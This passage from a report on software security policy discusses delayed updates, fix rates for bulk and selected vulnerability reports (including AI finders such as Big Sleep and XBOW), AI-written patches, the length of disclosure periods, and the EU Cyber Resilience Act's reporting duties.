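Waiting also works only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime. According to Integrity360, FutureSearch noticed the LiteLLM attack because the malware accidentally started so many copies of itself that it crashed a computer. Quieter malware might have gone unnoticed for more than a week. Registries and security firms can scan new packages automatically, so detection doesn't depend entirely on early users. No study cited here measures how many malicious releases a given waiting period would stop.

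On balance, waiting several days to update, with an exception for security fixes, is better for most projects than either extreme. The wait adds little risk when no flaw is public, and the exception avoids delaying a fix that an advisory has announced.

### Do more reports lead to more fixes?

Updates can deliver only fixes that exist. As mentioned earlier, Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of carefully selected reports but only 5% to 26% of those sent in bulk. The table shows most of the programmes they compared:

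| Programme | How it reports flaws | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, automated testing for open-source projects | Through the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Project Zero, Google's research team | Selected reports | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Selected reports | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, automated testing for the Linux kernel | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
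| Patch the Planet, a programme on a site run by Trail of Bits | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW, a commercial AI agent | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

Anthropic's two sets of reports, described earlier, are also in the bulk group, at 25% and 5%.

This comparison is uncontrolled because the reports differed in severity, validity and the time allowed for repairs. Lbath and colleagues counted Project Zero's results in February 2022 for reports made from 2019 to 2021, so some vendors had more than two years. Project Zero also often reports to large companies with paid security staff. Part of the gap would remain even if every finder contacted maintainers in the same way.

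AI authorship can't be the whole explanation either. Big Sleep, an AI system, has one of the highest rates, while syzbot had a low rate before language models could do this work. The accuracy of reports also varies widely between projects. Maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, confirmed about 5% of reports in 2025, compared with 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library.

Maintainers can receive more accurate reports than they can handle. If a team can check and repair 50 flaws a month but receives 200 valid reports, its backlog grows by 150 a month, and a better search tool makes it grow faster. Lbath and colleagues therefore advise people who search for flaws with AI to send only confirmed ones, each with a proposed fix. They also suggest that funders pay for reviews and patches before paying for more discoveries.

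#### AI-written patches

Some evidence suggests that supplying a patch helps. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches from what appears to be Patch the Planet, although they had fixed the flaws in only 24% of its reports. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the programme may have written patches for the easier flaws. Maintainers also accepted every patch that PortGPT, an AI agent, submitted to adapt existing fixes to older versions of the Linux kernel, but adapting a fix is a narrower task than designing a new one.

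Unreviewed patches are riskier. In one benchmark, a language model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities. In another, a model that judged whether patches were correct disagreed with a careful human reader in 15% of cases. OpenAI reports that only 0.53% of the fixes made by its Defense Factory, a repair system for selected partners, had to be reversed. However, this figure comes from the developer, and a patch that leaves part of a flaw open may never cause a problem visible enough for anyone to reverse it.

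AI searches seem most useful to organisations that can repair what they find. Mozilla, Microsoft and Google's Chrome team all reported many times more fixes after searching their own code. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* counts 423 security fixes from Mozilla in one month. These numbers don't show how many flaws remain, and a small AI project without paid maintainers couldn't expect the same result.

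### How long should details stay private?

People who find a vulnerability commonly give the maintainer 90 days to release a fix before publishing the details. This makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw during that time. If several people can find it with the same AI tools, keeping it secret may help attackers more than users.

Himanshu Anand, a security researcher, argues that the 90-day disclosure period no longer protects anybody. According to Tom's Hardware, he reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop get expensive goods for free, and learned that ten other researchers had reported it over six weeks. He also used AI to write an exploit for a published, patched React flaw in 30 minutes. Anand wants developers to treat every critical flaw as if attackers were already using it and fix it immediately.

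Other cases support his concern about duplicate discoveries. Lbath and colleagues report that within six weeks three parties found PHP2Shell, the PHP flaw that someone tried to exploit before its disclosure. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

The case for keeping a private period is that publishing a flaw doesn't fix it. In the Zero Day Initiative's records, the median repair took at least 96 days in every year since 2016. If the same vendors had worked at the same pace under a strict 90-day limit, the details of more than half of those flaws would have come out before the fix. Both users and attackers would then have known about flaws that users couldn't patch.

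Early attacks have not become more common in CISA's records either, as described earlier. Anand's shop is also a special case, because many people look for flaws in live shopping sites to earn rewards, and the owner can fix the site for every customer at once. Publishing a flaw in a self-hosted inference server, by contrast, leaves each owner to fix their own server before attackers exploit it.

The main dispute is over how likely a second person is to find the flaw. The older estimate of 5.7% a year implies a chance of only 1.4% over 90 days. If the true rate for easily found flaws were 50% a year, the chance would be 16% over 90 days and about 5.5% over 30. A 30-day deadline would then be more useful, though still only if maintainers could finish the fix in that time. Past repair times don't show whether they could, because deadlines probably affect how quickly maintainers work.

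A fixed maximum period before disclosure, with conditions for shortening it, seems better than one rule for every flaw. A second independent report of the flaw should shorten the period, and evidence of an attack should end it, because users then need a warning even if they can only disconnect the software. Otherwise, a maintainer who is making progress should get the full period.

Partial disclosure is another option. Since July 2025, within a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero has announced which product is affected and when the disclosure deadline falls, while withholding technical details. Downstream projects can then prepare to adopt the fix when it comes.

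For open-source software, the private period effectively ends when the fix appears in the public code. AI systems can turn such a fix into an attack within hours, so maintainers should publish the release and the advisory at the same time as the fix. MONAI Label's users instead waited 30 days for the advisory and 34 for the release.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires companies that sell software or connected devices in the European Union to follow some of these practices. In the text adopted in 2024, reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, and most other duties from 11 December 2027.

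A manufacturer has to report a vulnerability in its product once it learns that someone is actively exploiting it:

| Deadline | What the manufacturer submits |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | An early warning |
| 72 hours after learning of it | A description of the flaw, the attack and any measures taken |
| 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | A final report |

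The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. Severe incidents that affect a product's security have similar deadlines. The reporting requirement also covers software released before 2027.

These duties could shorten the time between an attack and a public warning. They set no deadline for the fix, and they don't apply to a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. While the EU was drafting the law, security specialists objected that a collection of reports on unfixed flaws would attract attackers. In exceptional cases, the final text lets the team that receives a report delay sharing it with other countries, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

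The duties that start in December 2027 cover more of the lag. Manufacturers will have to:

- sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings
- turn on automatic security updates by default where these are suitable, and let users opt out
- fix vulnerabilities without delay during a support period that normally lasts at least five years
- keep an SBOM that covers at least the product's direct dependencies
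- deliver security fixes separately from new features where this is technically feasible.

The last duty could help AI software in particular. Under it, for example, teams could have installed the critical fix in PyTorch 2.6 without the change that stopped some old models from loading. The SBOM duty is weaker, because a list of direct dependencies could include OpenCV but leave out the copy of FFmpeg inside it.

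Open-source developers who don't supply their software commercially have no duties under the Act. A company that builds their code into a product is responsible for the whole product. It must report any flaw it finds in a component to the component's maintainers, and share the code for any fix it writes with them. Volunteer maintainers could get more help as a result, or they could receive more reports than they can handle.

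The Act sets lighter rules for "stewards", which are organisations, such as foundations, that support open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and, if they take part in the development, report exploited flaws, but regulators can't fine them. How the Act treats a company that gives away a framework and sells a hosted version depends on how the company earns money from each. A purely hosted AI service may fall outside the Act, because the rules cover remote processing only when a product can't function without it.

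It is too early to measure the Act's effect, because the reporting duties have applied for only a few months and the wider duties haven't started. Lbath and colleagues graded some measures that the Act will require, such as automatic updates, but their figures for automatic updates predate the Act. Companies file their notifications confidentially, so outsiders will struggle to check whether warnings now arrive sooner. ENISA must report on trends in the notifications every two years, with the first report due by September 2028.
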